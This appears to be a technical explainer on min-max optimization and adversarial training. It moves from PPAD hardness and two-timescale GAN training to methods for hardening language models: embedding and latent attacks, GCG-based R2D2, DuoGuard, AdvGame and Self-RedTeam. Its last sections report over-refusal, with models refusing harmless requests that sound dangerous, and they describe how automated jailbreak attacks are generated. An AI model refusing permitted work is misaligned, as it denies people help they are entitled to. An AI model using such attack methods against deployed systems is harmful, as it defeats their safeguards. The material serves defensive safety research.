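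A weaker goal is an approximate local equilibrium, where neither player can gain more than ε by moving a distance of at most r. If the payoff is smooth and r is small enough for the given ε, such a point always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows an efficient general method, and it includes finding Nash equilibria in ordinary games. An algorithm that can only query the payoff and its gradient may need exponentially many queries. Finding an approximate local minimum of a single function is easier, since the number of queries grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

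Daskalakis and colleagues explain the difference by following a path on which the players take turns improving their own payoffs. If both players minimize the same function, its value falls with every move, so the path can never return to an earlier point. In a min-max problem, one player lowers the value and the other raises it, so the path can loop, and the value at a point is a poor measure of how far along the path that point is.

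Their proof uses linked constraints, meaning that one player's choice limits what the other may do. Adversarial training normally has no such link, since changing the network's weights does not change ε. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that, with linked constraints, even bilinear payoffs, the family that includes θδ, can be hard.

Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, prove that the problem remains PPAD-hard without linked constraints, even when each player only chooses numbers between 0 and 1. They also conclude that gradient descent-ascent, unlike gradient descent, has no single quantity that its updates steadily improve (a potential function). This conclusion assumes that some PPAD problems cannot be turned into a search for a point where such a quantity stops improving,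 which is a stronger assumption than the usual one that PPAD problems have no efficient solution. It also concerns min-max problems in general, and particular games can still have a potential function.

These theorems are about the hardest payoffs, so they do not show that training any particular network is hard. They also do not apply when the payoff is concave in δ and no constraints link the players. In that case, several algorithms find approximate solutions efficiently. A program that could compute exact best responses would not need to search for an equilibrium, but computing them is also NP-hard for deep networks.

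## Two-timescale updates, inner loops and unrolling

A learned adversary can stay close to its best response without full retraining if it adapts much faster than the learner changes. Two ways to do this are a higher learning rate for the adversary and several adversary steps for each learner step. A third method, unrolling, computes the learner's update by accounting for how the adversary's next few steps would respond to it. In this section, δ denotes what the adversary stores, either a perturbation or network weights.

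### Why the slow player sees the fast one as settled

The theory behind unequal learning rates comes from stochastic approximation, the study of step-by-step updates based on noisy measurements. Vivek Borkar proved the central theorem in 1997, and *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) applied it to GANs. Suppose the learning rate at step n is aₙ for the learner and bₙ for the adversary. Both rates shrink towards zero, slowly enough that each has an infinite sum but fast enough that their squares have finite sums. The ratio aₙ/bₙ also shrinks to zero, so the adversary becomes ever faster relative to the learner.

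Over a stretch of training in which the adversary moves a long way, the learner hardly moves at all. We can therefore treat θ as frozen, and δ follows dδ/dt = ∂L/∂δ. Assume that this always brings δ to a single resting point r(θ), which changes smoothly enough with θ. Over a much longer stretch, in which the learner does move a long way, the adversary has had time to settle at every θ along the route. The learner therefore follows

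dθ/dt = −∂L/∂θ, evaluated at δ = r(θ)

If r(θ) is the unique best response, then by Danskin's theorem the right-hand side equals minus the gradient of φ. The learner therefore descends the worst-case loss, even though the program never recomputes the adversary from scratch.

Borkar's theorem also needs smooth gradients, noise with bounded variance, parameters that stay bounded, and a single resting point θ* for the learner's own equation. Training then converges to θ* and r(θ*) with probability 1. Heusel and colleagues require only a local resting point, and they note that ReLU networks fail the smoothness condition.

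Practitioners usually fix τ, the adversary's learning rate divided by the learner's, rather than let it grow without limit, so the adversary always lags a little. *Convergence Rates of Two-Time-Scale Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics for Solving Nonconvex Min-Max Problems* (2021) analyzes this case in continuous time, again by first studying the fast player with the slow one held fixed.

### Two examples in continuous time

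Take the penalized version of the circling game, θδ − δ²/2, with best response δ = θ and worst-case loss θ²/2. Exact descent gives dθ/dt = −θ, so θ shrinks at rate 1. With a learned adversary the equations are

dθ/dt = −δ and dδ/dt = τ(θ − δ)

Solutions shrink or grow like exp(λt), where λ² + τλ + τ = 0. At τ = 1, both values of λ are complex, and θ and δ spiral inwards. If they start at θ = 1 and δ = 0, θ reaches zero at time 2.4, but δ is still 0.30 and pushes θ on to −0.16. The worst-case loss rises from 0 to 0.013 as θ moves from zero to −0.16.

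At τ = 100 the two values of λ are −99 and −1.01. The fast one describes the adversary converging to its best response, and the slow one describes the learner, which now behaves almost exactly as it would under exact descent. The extra 0.01 arises because the adversary lags slightly behind θ as θ shrinks. The gap e = δ − θ obeys de/dt = θ − (τ − 1)e, so it soon settles near θ/99, which makes δ, and therefore the learner's update, about 1% too large.

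The worst-case loss φ(θ) can rise during training, but when τ is at least 1, the sum of φ(θ) and the adversary's shortfall, φ(θ) − L(θ, δ), never does. The shortfall here is e²/2, so the sum is θ²/2 + e²/2, which changes at the rate −θ² − (τ − 1)e². Training therefore lowers a fixed function that depends on both θ and δ, so whenever φ rises, the shortfall falls by more.

Now change the payoff to −θ²/2 + 2θδ − δ²/2. The best response is δ = 2θ and the worst-case loss is 3θ²/2, again with its minimum at zero. The equations become

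dθ/dt = θ − 2δ and dδ/dt = τ(2θ − δ)

and λ² + (τ − 1)λ + 3τ = 0. The pair approaches zero only if τ is greater than 1. Below that it spirals outwards, although the worst-case loss is a simple bowl with zero at the bottom.

| τ | Payoff θδ − δ²/2 | Payoff −θ²/2 + 2θδ − δ²/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Spirals in at rate 0.25 | Spirals out at rate 0.25 |
| 1 | Spirals in at rate 0.5 | Circles forever |
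| 4 | Shrinks at rate 2 | Spirals in at rate 1.5 |
| 100 | Shrinks at rate 1.01 | Shrinks at rate 3.13 |
| Exact best response | Shrinks at rate 1 | Shrinks at rate 3 |

The table measures time by the learner's steps, so it doesn't show that a high τ can take many more updates. The curvature of the adversary's payoff limits how large its steps can be, so in practice a high τ means slowing down the learner. With the adversary's learning rate fixed at 0.1, the pair in the θδ − δ²/2 column needs about 100 updates to get 100 times closer to zero at τ = 1, and about 4,600 at τ = 100, so closely imitating a best response is not the quickest way to reach the minimum here.

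### Local minimax points

The point (0, 0) is not a Nash equilibrium of −θ²/2 + 2θδ − δ²/2. If the adversary stayed at δ = 0, the learner could lower its loss, −θ²/2, by moving θ in either direction. But θ = 0 is the best choice for a learner that has to move first, because the adversary would answer any other θ with δ = 2θ, making the loss 3θ²/2.

Jin and colleagues introduced the term "local minimax point" for solutions of this kind, and illustrated it with a very similar payoff, −x² + 5xy − y². At such a point (θ*, δ*), δ* is a local maximum of the payoff for the learner's choice θ*. In addition, for every small enough radius, θ* is a local minimum of the highest loss that the adversary can reach within that radius of δ*. When θ and δ are single numbers, a point where both gradients vanish qualifies if

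∂²L/∂δ² < 0 and ∂²L/∂θ² − (∂²L/∂θ∂δ)² / (∂²L/∂δ²) > 0

In our example the second expression is −1 + 4 = 3, which is the curvature of φ. A local Nash equilibrium requires ∂²L/∂θ² to be positive or zero, but here it is −1. Every local Nash equilibrium is also a local minimax point, but some local minimax points are not local Nash equilibria.

Jin and colleagues prove that, as τ goes to infinity, the points that attract training are exactly the local minimax points, leaving aside degenerate cases such as those where the adversary's payoff is flat to second order. No single τ is enough for every payoff, however. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, fill in the middle: each non-degenerate local minimax point has its own finite threshold, above which it always attracts nearby starting points. With single numbers, the threshold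 comes from the condition

∂²L/∂θ² − τ · ∂²L/∂δ² > 0

which for our payoff is −1 + τ > 0. One of their own examples, with two numbers per player, has a threshold of 2. Local Nash equilibria that satisfy the second-order conditions strictly need no threshold, since they attract training at every τ. In larger problems the threshold is an eigenvalue of a matrix built from second derivatives at the solution, so nobody can use the formula to set the learning rates before finding the solution.

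A fast adversary also keeps training from converging to some false solutions. Rescaling part of another example from Fiez and Ratliff gives the payoff θ²/2 + θδ + δ²/4. At equal speeds (τ = 1), training converges to (0, 0), where δ = 0 gives the adversary its lowest payoff. If δ can range from −1 to 1, the training loss there is 0 but the worst-case loss is 1/4. When τ exceeds 2, the point repels training. Fiez and Ratliff prove that, except in degenerate cases, every false solution that attracts training at τ = 1 stops attracting it once τ exceeds some finite value.

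These results also show that two-timescale training need not converge to a local Nash equilibrium, contrary to the full title of the paper by Heusel and colleagues. For example, the payoff −θ²/2 + 2θδ − δ²/2 meets the conditions of Borkar's theorem, and training converges to (0, 0), which is a local minimax point but not a local Nash equilibrium.

### How large the ratio must be

Threshold results only describe behavior near a solution. *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2019) bounds the number of updates needed to get from any starting point to a stationary point of φ, meaning one where the gradient of φ has length at most ε (here a tolerance, not a limit on pixels). The paper allows the loss to be non-convex in θ but assumes that the loss is smooth, that φ has a lower bound, and that δ comes from a bounded convex set.

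When the payoff is also strongly concave in δ, let ℓ be the fastest rate at which its gradients change, μ its smallest downward curvature, and κ = ℓ/μ. Lin and colleagues set the adversary's learning rate near 1/ℓ and the learner's near 1/(κ²ℓ), which makes τ about κ². A rough calculation shows why κ is squared. One adversary step closes about 1/κ of the adversary's gap to the best response. One learner step with learning rate η moves the best response by up to κηg, where g is the length of the learner's gradient. These effects balance when the gap is about κ²ηg, which causes an error of up to ℓκ²ηg in the learner's gradient. The error is smaller than g only if η is below 1/(κ²ℓ).

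| Payoff in δ | Ratio τ with exact gradients | Gradients needed, exact | Gradients needed, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly concave | κ² | κ²/ε² | κ³/ε⁴ |
| Concave | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε⁶ | 1/ε⁸ |

The entries leave out constants that do not depend on ε or κ. With exact gradients, halving the tolerance multiplies the work by 4 in the strongly concave case and by 64 in the concave case. The guarantee is also weaker in the concave case because φ can have corners. The learner is guaranteed only to end up close to a point with a small subgradient.

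In both cases the guarantee covers an iterate picked at random from the whole run, not the last one. This matters in the game θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, where a continuous-time learner that starts far from zero ends up swinging between −1/√τ and 1/√τ forever. A faster adversary reduces the amplitude (0.1 at τ = 100 and 0.01 at τ = 10,000) but never stops the oscillation, because the payoff has no curvature in δ to damp it.

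Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima around ordinary images, so adversarial training of neural networks does not generally have the concave payoff that Lin and colleagues attribute to it. Lin and colleagues' experiment fits their theory better because it uses the penalized attack of Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, whose penalty is meant to make the attack's payoff strongly concave. The baseline took 20 attack steps per learner step, with a learning rate of 0.001 for both. The two-timescale version took one attack step per learner step and cut the learner's rate to 0.00005, so τ was 20. It reached higher test accuracy in the same training time on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing pictures. *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2024) later extended the analysis to losses with corners.

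Concavity is a lot to ask of an adversary with network weights. A weaker assumption is the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition,

½‖∂L/∂δ‖² ≥ μ(φ(θ) − L(θ, δ))

Under this condition, the adversary's gradient vanishes only at a global maximum, although the payoff need not be concave. In *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics*, Mourrat (2026) constructs a payoff that satisfies the condition for both players and has a single equilibrium. When the players move at equal speeds, they circle the equilibrium forever from some starting points, but they reach it if they start close enough. Mourrat notes that earlier work had proved convergence under the same condition when the two speeds differ enough.

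Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, settles how much separation is enough when only the adversary's problem satisfies the condition. For any ratio much smaller than κ², Ha builds a payoff on which the learner keeps a fixed distance from the minimum of φ, even with exact gradients and even though φ is a quadratic bowl. Alternating the updates does not help. A ratio much larger than κ² wastes time, because the learner's steps become needlessly small. Noise makes this worse: a random disturbance to the adversary pushes the learner off course, and with a large ratio the learner takes far longer to recover than the disturbance took to do its damage. (Ha's circling payoff satisfies only the PŁ condition, so it does not prove that strongly concave problems need κ² as well. Near a solution, a ratio of order κ is enough for those.)

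Even with the best ratio, the method is slower than it has to be. Ha proves that it needs about κ²/ε² updates without noise, and that noise adds a term proportional to κ⁴/ε⁴. Smoothed-AGDA, a more elaborate method, replaces κ² with κ and κ⁴ with κ². At κ = 100, this reduces the noiseless term by a factor of 100 and the noise term by a factor of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Methods from 2025 and 2026 that add momentum improve the noise term from 1/ε⁴ to 1/ε³, under stronger assumptions about the noise. Ha's lower bounds apply to a fixed ratio and learning rates that never increase, so an unusual schedule might still do better.

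### Faster discriminators in GANs

Heusel and colleagues tested separate learning rates on image generators, including DCGAN, a convolutional GAN, trained on LSUN, a collection of bedroom photographs. They scored each generator by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the mean and covariance of an image classifier's internal features on real and generated pictures. A lower FID is better.

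| Model and data | Discriminator's rate ÷ generator's | FID, separate rates | FID, equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, CelebA | 1/50 | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | 1/5 | 36.9 | 37.7 |
| DCGAN, LSUN | 1/10 | 57.5 | 70.4 |
| WGAN-GP, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| WGAN-GP, LSUN | 3 | 9.5 | 20.5 |

Separate learning rates gave better results every time, and training was steadier. With equal rates, all the DCGAN runs on CelebA and LSUN eventually diverged. But in the DCGAN experiments the generator's rate was higher, by up to 50 times, whereas under the theory the discriminator's should be. Heusel and colleagues reply that a learning rate does not directly measure how much one network disturbs the other. That is fair, but it also means that the theory could not be used to predict which rate should be higher. The DCGAN results support tuning two rates instead of one, but give little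 support for a fast adversary.

The WGAN-GP comparison has a different complication, which is that both versions have a fast discriminator. WGAN-GP is a version of the Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator, usually called a critic, gives each picture an unbounded score. In the equal-rates baseline, the critic already took five steps per generator step on images and ten on text. Heusel and colleagues replaced these with a single step at three times the generator's learning rate and compared the two versions at similar training times. The experiment therefore shows that raising the critic's learning rate took less computation than giving it extra steps.

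Jin and colleagues note that, for small learning rates, k adversary steps have nearly the same effect as one step at k times the rate. Several small steps take more computation, but they can follow a curved payoff where one large step would overshoot.

A well-trained critic is useful in the Wasserstein GAN because it gives the generator a slope to follow. In the Dirac-GAN (real data at 0, generated data at θ), a perfect discriminator from the original GAN provides no slope, but a critic whose score changes no faster than its input can reach a payoff of |θ|, which slopes towards the data from everywhere. With a linear critic, the payoff is again θδ with δ between −1 and 1, and training against a fresh best response works well on this payoff.

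Heusel and colleagues also ran a toy problem with the payoff (1 + x²)(100 − y²), minimized over x and maximized over y. Training diverged with a learning rate of 0.01 for both variables and converged fastest with 0.0001 for x and 0.01 for y. This is weak evidence about timescales, because the payoff near the solution is 100 times more curved in x than in y. A rate of 0.01 therefore makes x jump across zero to almost the same distance on the other side, regardless of how y moves. The swapped rates also converged, as they should at a Nash equilibrium, but more slowly.

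Fiez and Ratliff found that using different learning rates for the generator and discriminator could help GANs on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, and that the best ratio depended on how heavily they penalized the discriminator's gradient. This fits the examples above, since the penalty adds curvature to the adversary's problem, and a problem with more curvature needs less separation between the rates.

### Unrolling the adversary's future steps

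However many steps the adversary takes, the learner's update still treats the result as a constant. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, put back the missing reaction. In each round the program does the following:

1. Copy the discriminator and train the copy for K steps against the current generator, which gives parameters ψᴷ that depend on θ.
2. Compute the generator's loss against the copy, L(θ, ψᴷ).
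3. Differentiate this loss with respect to θ, including the path through all K training steps, and update the generator.
4. Discard the copy and give the real discriminator one ordinary step.

The gradient in step 3 has two terms from the chain rule, ∂L/∂θ and (∂L/∂ψᴷ) · (dψᴷ/dθ). If the discriminator took K real steps instead, the gradient would include only the first term. The second term is absent when K = 0 and disappears again in the limit of large K, for which Metz and colleagues cite Danskin. Unrolling therefore makes a difference only for intermediate K, when the adversary is partly trained.

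On the circling game θδ, one unrolled step of size h turns the learner's loss into θδ + hθ². The extra term pulls θ towards zero, and the circle becomes an inward spiral. On θδ − δ²/2 we can compare unrolling with ordinary inner steps exactly. K steps of size h multiply the adversary's gap by q = (1 − h)ᴷ. The learner's gradient is then

- θ − q(θ − δ) if it treats the trained adversary as a constant
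- θ − q²(θ − δ) if it differentiates through the steps

The gradient of φ is θ, so unrolling squares the error factor. With h = 0.5 and K = 5, q is 3% and q² is 0.1%. The unrolled loss still depends on the stored δ, so it is not a fixed function of θ, but as K increases, that dependence shrinks twice as fast.

In a test with eight clusters of points arranged in a circle, an ordinary GAN's generator moved from one cluster to the next without covering them all. With ten unrolled steps, the generator spread over all eight. Metz and colleagues also tried training a copy of the discriminator ahead of each generator update without differentiating through that training, but this worked less well than full unrolling.

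A harder test joined three handwritten digits into one picture, which gives 1,000 possible combinations, and counted how many of them the generator could produce:

| Discriminator's size relative to the generator | K = 0 | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| One half | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

Ten unrolled steps helped at both sizes. A single step made no clear difference with the larger discriminator, where the standard error without unrolling (K = 0) was 141. Doubling the discriminator's size without unrolling helped more than adding ten unrolled steps to the smaller one. Unrolling can bring an adversary closer to its best parameters, but it can't make the network express more than its size allows.

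### Stuck adversaries and swapped speeds

All of these methods move the adversary uphill from its current position, so if its payoff has several peaks, a faster adversary only reaches the nearest one sooner. Jin and colleagues give the example payoff 0.2θδ − cos δ. If δ ranges from −2π to 2π, the worst-case loss is lowest at θ = 0, where it has a corner like that of |θ| and the adversary does equally well at δ = π and δ = −π. But an adversary at π gives the learner a gradient of 0.63, so the learner decreases θ, and the adversary stays on the same peak however large τ is. By the time θ reaches −1, the training loss has fallen from 1 to 0.39, while the worst-case loss, now at the other peak, has risen from 1 to 1.65.

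One advantage of recomputing the attack is that random restarts could find the other peak. The widely separated perturbations that Cevher found on images had similar losses at the current θ. This doesn't rule out the problem in the example, where the two peaks are exactly equal at the start. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) interprets a local minimax point as robustness against infinitesimal changes in the adversary's choice. This is much weaker than robustness over the whole perturbation set.

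If the learner is the faster player, training aims at max-min instead of min-max, because the learner stays near its best response while the adversary slowly raises the learner's minimized loss. For example, with the payoff (θ − δ)² and both numbers between 0 and 1, the min-max solution is θ = 1/2, where the worst-case loss is 1/4. If training starts at θ = 0.2 and δ = 0.6, and the adversary moves at τ = 0.1 times the learner's speed, both converge to about 0.64. The training loss there is zero, but the worst-case loss is 0.42.

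For convex-concave payoffs, where the order of play does not affect the value, Lin and colleagues suggest training twice, once with a slow learner and once with a slow adversary. The slow players' choices from the two runs together form an approximate Nash equilibrium.

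## Adversarial training of language models

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in a web page, email or file that the model reads while doing a task for someone else. Adversarial training exposes the model to such attacks and rewards it for responding safely, so the attack text takes the place of the perturbation δ. Both best-response and learned adversaries are in use. Some methods recompute the attack at every training step, some maintain a pool of prompts that they keep improving, and others train a language model to write the attacks.

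### Why the worst prompt is out of reach

An exact best response would be the allowed text that gives the learner its highest loss. If the adversary may add 20 tokens to a request and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible additions. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, call finding it a combinatorial problem with exponentially many solutions, and consider it too computationally demanding to solve during training.

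The set of additions is finite, so one of them must give the highest loss, and the worst-case loss φ(θ) is well defined. Danskin's theorem applies to it if the loss changes smoothly with θ. The maximizer is hard to find because tokens are discrete, so an attack can't change one slightly, as PGD does with a pixel. The gradient only indicates which token changes might raise the loss, and the attack has to test candidates by running the model. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that GCG, a widely used attack of this kind, takes 20 minutes to produce one prompt against a model with 7 billion parameters. That prompt is not guaranteed to be the worst one.

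### Perturbing embeddings

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Xhonneux and colleagues perturb these numbers instead of the text, which makes gradient steps possible again. Each embedding can move by up to ε, which they set to between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding. For each batch, their method, CAT, computes a perturbation with ten gradient steps and then takes a learner step on

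L = −log p(safe reply) + log p(harmful reply) − log p(ordinary text)

The first two terms use the perturbed prompt. The third uses ordinary conversations, to keep the model from refusing everything. The attack raises only the second term, so the attacker's payoff again differs from the learner's loss.

No perturbation carries over to the next batch, so the training objective is a fixed function of θ. A variant called CAPO drops the ordinary text and compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training, so its objective is also fixed.

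However, the worst case over embeddings doesn't bound the worst case over text in either direction. Most perturbed embeddings match no token, so they may do more damage than any text could. But a text attack can add new tokens, while this attack only shifts the embeddings of existing tokens.

Experiments must therefore test whether the robustness carries over to text, and the results are encouraging. PAIR, an automated attack that uses another language model to write prompts, was tested on only 40 harmful requests. It succeeded on 4 of them against Zephyr-7B trained with CAT, and on 16 against Zephyr-7B trained with R2D2, a method that trains on GCG prompts. Fine-tuning a different model with CAPO's loss but no attack gave no robustness. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG, but their p-value of 0.0075 corresponds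 to only four data points.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) tries to explain these results through the way models learn from examples in their prompts. *MixAT* (2025) extends them by adding some text attacks to the embedding attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT's running time as comparable to CAT's.

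### Perturbing hidden activations

Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations, which are the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) run a PGD attack at four layers at once, with a separate limit for each layer. The attack makes a harmful reply more likely and the safe reply less likely. When the attack only made the safe reply less likely, the trained model did about as well on some tests and much worse on others.

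With Llama 3 8B, ordinary refusal training reduced GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 3.9%, and adding embedding and latent attacks reduced it to 0.9%. PAIR's success rate rose from 8.9% to 14.3% with refusal training alone but fell to 3.3% with the added attacks. The model trained with the added attacks lost about 2.5 points on a test of general knowledge. In another experiment, the combined method needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours, so counting passes exaggerates the saving.

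Sheshadri and colleagues found that the trained Llama model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, tested requests that are harmless but sound dangerous. Latent adversarial training cut Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with these requests from 92.4% to 0.4%. Part of this drop may be due to how they ran latent adversarial training, which was a rival to their own method, but the result does suggest that Sheshadri and colleagues' test was too easy.

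### R2D2's pool of prompts

Mazeika and colleagues wanted to train on actual text, which ruled out running a fresh GCG attack for each update. Their method, R2D2, keeps a pool of 180 prompts. For each update, it draws 8 prompts, runs five more GCG steps on each against the current model, and trains the model to refuse them. Every 50 updates, it resets 20% of the pool to keep the prompts varied.

The 500 updates took 16 hours on eight GPUs, or 128 GPU hours. At 20 minutes per prompt, computing all 4,000 attacks from scratch would have taken about 1,300 GPU hours. The saving comes from reusing earlier attacks, as in the work on reusing image perturbations, which Mazeika and colleagues cite. As with the stored image perturbations, the loss depends on the pool of stored attacks as well as on θ. A prompt comes up only about once every 22 updates, so the earlier steps of its attack were optimized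 against a noticeably older model.

R2D2 reduced GCG's success rate to 5.9%, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. It helped less against PAIR and other attacks that differ from the one used in training. Mazeika and colleagues suggest training against several different attacks.

### A generator against a safety classifier

DuoGuard, from Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, trains a language model as the adversary. The learner is a small classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. The adversary rewrites labelled examples, in any language it supports, so that the classifier gets them wrong. If p is the distribution of the adversary's texts and ℓ(x) is the classifier's loss on text x, the adversary maximizes

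(average of ℓ(x) over p) − β · KL(p, p₀)

where p₀ is the distribution before training and KL measures how far p has moved from it. If p can be any distribution, the best response has a formula: p*(x) is proportional to p₀(x) · exp(ℓ(x)/β). Substituting it gives the classifier's loss against an exact best response,

β · log(average of exp(ℓ(x)/β) over p₀)

which is a fixed function of the classifier's parameters. A small β brings it close to the worst loss on any text that p₀ can produce, and a large β brings it close to the ordinary average.

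Even with a formula, this loss can be impractical to compute. Suppose one text in a million from p₀ has a loss of 10 and all the others have a loss of 0. The formula then gives 0.02 at β = 1, 3.1 at β = 0.5 and 8.6 at β = 0.1. An estimate from 1,000 random texts would almost always miss the high-loss text and give 0. Training a generator is a way to find such texts without relying on random sampling.

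Deng and colleagues prove that alternating exact best responses converge to a Nash equilibrium for a suitable β, but the proof assumes that both players can choose any distribution, including ones their networks can't express. The actual program also differs from the proof because it saves every text that the classifier gets wrong and, each round, retrains the classifier from scratch on the growing collection. Each new classifier therefore trains against all the earlier generators. A classifier with half a billion parameters trained this way beat larger ones by about 10% on average across languages, which shows that the data are useful but not that the game reached an equilibrium.

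### AdvGame

AdvGame, from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* by Paulus and colleagues, trains an attacker and a defender with separate weights. The attacker rewrites a request, and a judge model compares pairs of replies. The attacker earns its reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or declines to help directly with a harmless one. Paulus and colleagues avoid a zero-sum game because an attacker could win one just by making the defender produce gibberish.

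The game between attacker and defender has a unique Nash equilibrium if the defender can choose its reply to each prompt independently. The best reply to a prompt then doesn't depend on which attacker sends it or how often, so an ideal defender would end up the same against any attacker that covered every prompt. Real networks use the same weights for every prompt and are trained on few of the possible prompts, so the attacker matters because it determines which prompts the defender trains on.

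Their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B show how much. The table gives the attack success rate on three sets of prewritten adversarial prompts.

| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker not trained to succeed | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores replies one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No running average of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

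Training the attacker halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak and hardly changed it on HarmBench. The program normally generates its training attacks and replies using running averages of the two models' past weights. Removing this averaging, as shown in the last row, did far more harm than leaving the attacker untrained.

### One model as attacker and defender

Self-RedTeam, the method of Liu, Jiang and colleagues, uses one language model for both roles. A round works as follows:

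1. The program draws a harmful or harmless request from a dataset.
2. The model, with instructions to attack, rewrites the request after some private reasoning.
3. The same model, with instructions to defend, sees only the rewritten request and answers it.
4. A separate reward model judges whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.
5. The program computes a reward for each role and updates the shared weights.

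(Half the requests skip the rewriting, so the defender also practises on plain ones.)

The safety theorem applies to an idealized game. The defender gets −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a refusal, and 0 or more for any other safe answer, and the attacker's payoff is the negative of the defender's. At a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every prompt safely. If it answered some prompt unsafely, the attacker could send that prompt every time, so the attacker's equilibrium strategy must already give the defender −1. But the defender could then get 0 by refusing every prompt, so the two strategies would not be an equilibrium.

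The same reasoning works without an equilibrium. Refusing everything guarantees the defender at least 0 on every prompt, so a defender with the best possible worst-case reward must also get at least 0 on every prompt. Minimizing φ would therefore give the same guarantee. The proof assumes the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt, but language models usually sample their answers. For sampled answers, the argument shows only that the average reward is at least 0, and a model whose safe answers each earned 1 could meet that condition while answering unsafely half the time.

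Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium. The training rewards also differ from the idealized ones. The main rewards, for harm and refusal, are zero-sum, but both roles also earn a reward for formatting their output correctly, and the attacker earns one for preserving the intent of the original request. Both can gain from these additional rewards at once, so their total rewards are no longer zero-sum.

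In an appendix, they reinterpret the extra terms as penalties that approximate limits on each player's strategies, and argue that the theorem applies to the resulting zero-sum game. One of those limits forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests, which rules out the always-refusing defender that the proof relies on. Assuming that some permitted defender is safe on every prompt could repair the argument, but that is a stronger assumption.

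The zero-sum part can also leave the defender with no reason to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. If the rewards for harm and refusal are each worth 1 and the judge considers a request harmless, a harmful answer earns the defender −1 + 1 = 0, and a refusal earns +1 − 1 = 0.

### What sharing weights does to training

If the attacker and defender have separate weights, a training program can give the attacker a higher learning rate, so that it adapts while the defender hardly changes. Paulus and colleagues report only one learning rate, so they don't seem to have used this option. Self-RedTeam uses one model for both roles and adds their gradients into a single step, so whatever changes the attacker also changes the defender. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also uses one model, and balances the two rewards with a weight λ. Adjusting λ changes how much each reward affects the shared weights,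 but it cannot keep one role fixed while the other adapts.

The payoff θδ gives an extreme example. If both players must use the same number w, the defender's step is −ηw and the attacker's is +ηw. The steps cancel, so w never changes, although the only equilibrium is w = 0. A large network can avoid this by responding differently to the attacker's and defender's instructions. Even so, Liu and colleagues found it critical to normalize the rewards separately for each role.

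Sharing weights also means that θ determines the attacker, so the defender's loss is a fixed function of θ, unlike in AdvGame. But the updates don't follow the gradient of that loss. The model could lower that loss by becoming a worse attacker, whereas the training rule rewards the attacking role for succeeding. Paulus and colleagues object to sharing weights because the attacking role may learn to refuse to write attacks, and because they consider a model that can write harmful attacks necessarily unsafe as a defender.

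### How well self-play works

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training only one role. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used the same approach in 86.3% of its attacks. With self-play, no approach exceeded 30%, and the attacks were 17.8% more diverse, measured by similarity in meaning.

To test the defender, they trained another copy of Qwen2.5-14B on a fixed set of attacks. Both versions in the table also trained on ordinary conversations.

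| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.9% | 74.2% | 13.1% |
| Defender only | 12.2% | 50.5% | 8.4% |
| Self-play | 8.0% | 37.2% | 6.4% |

These are attack success rates on adversarial prompts. Self-play did best on all three sets, but training on fixed attacks gave more than half of the improvement each time.

Liu and colleagues also report that self-play improved the safety of already aligned models by up to 95%. That figure matches the result for Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests without adversarial rewriting, where the success rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Across their safety benchmarks, the four aligned models improved by 33% to 45% on average. After training, an adaptive attack planned over several turns of conversation still succeeded 62% to 80% of the time against the three Qwen models.

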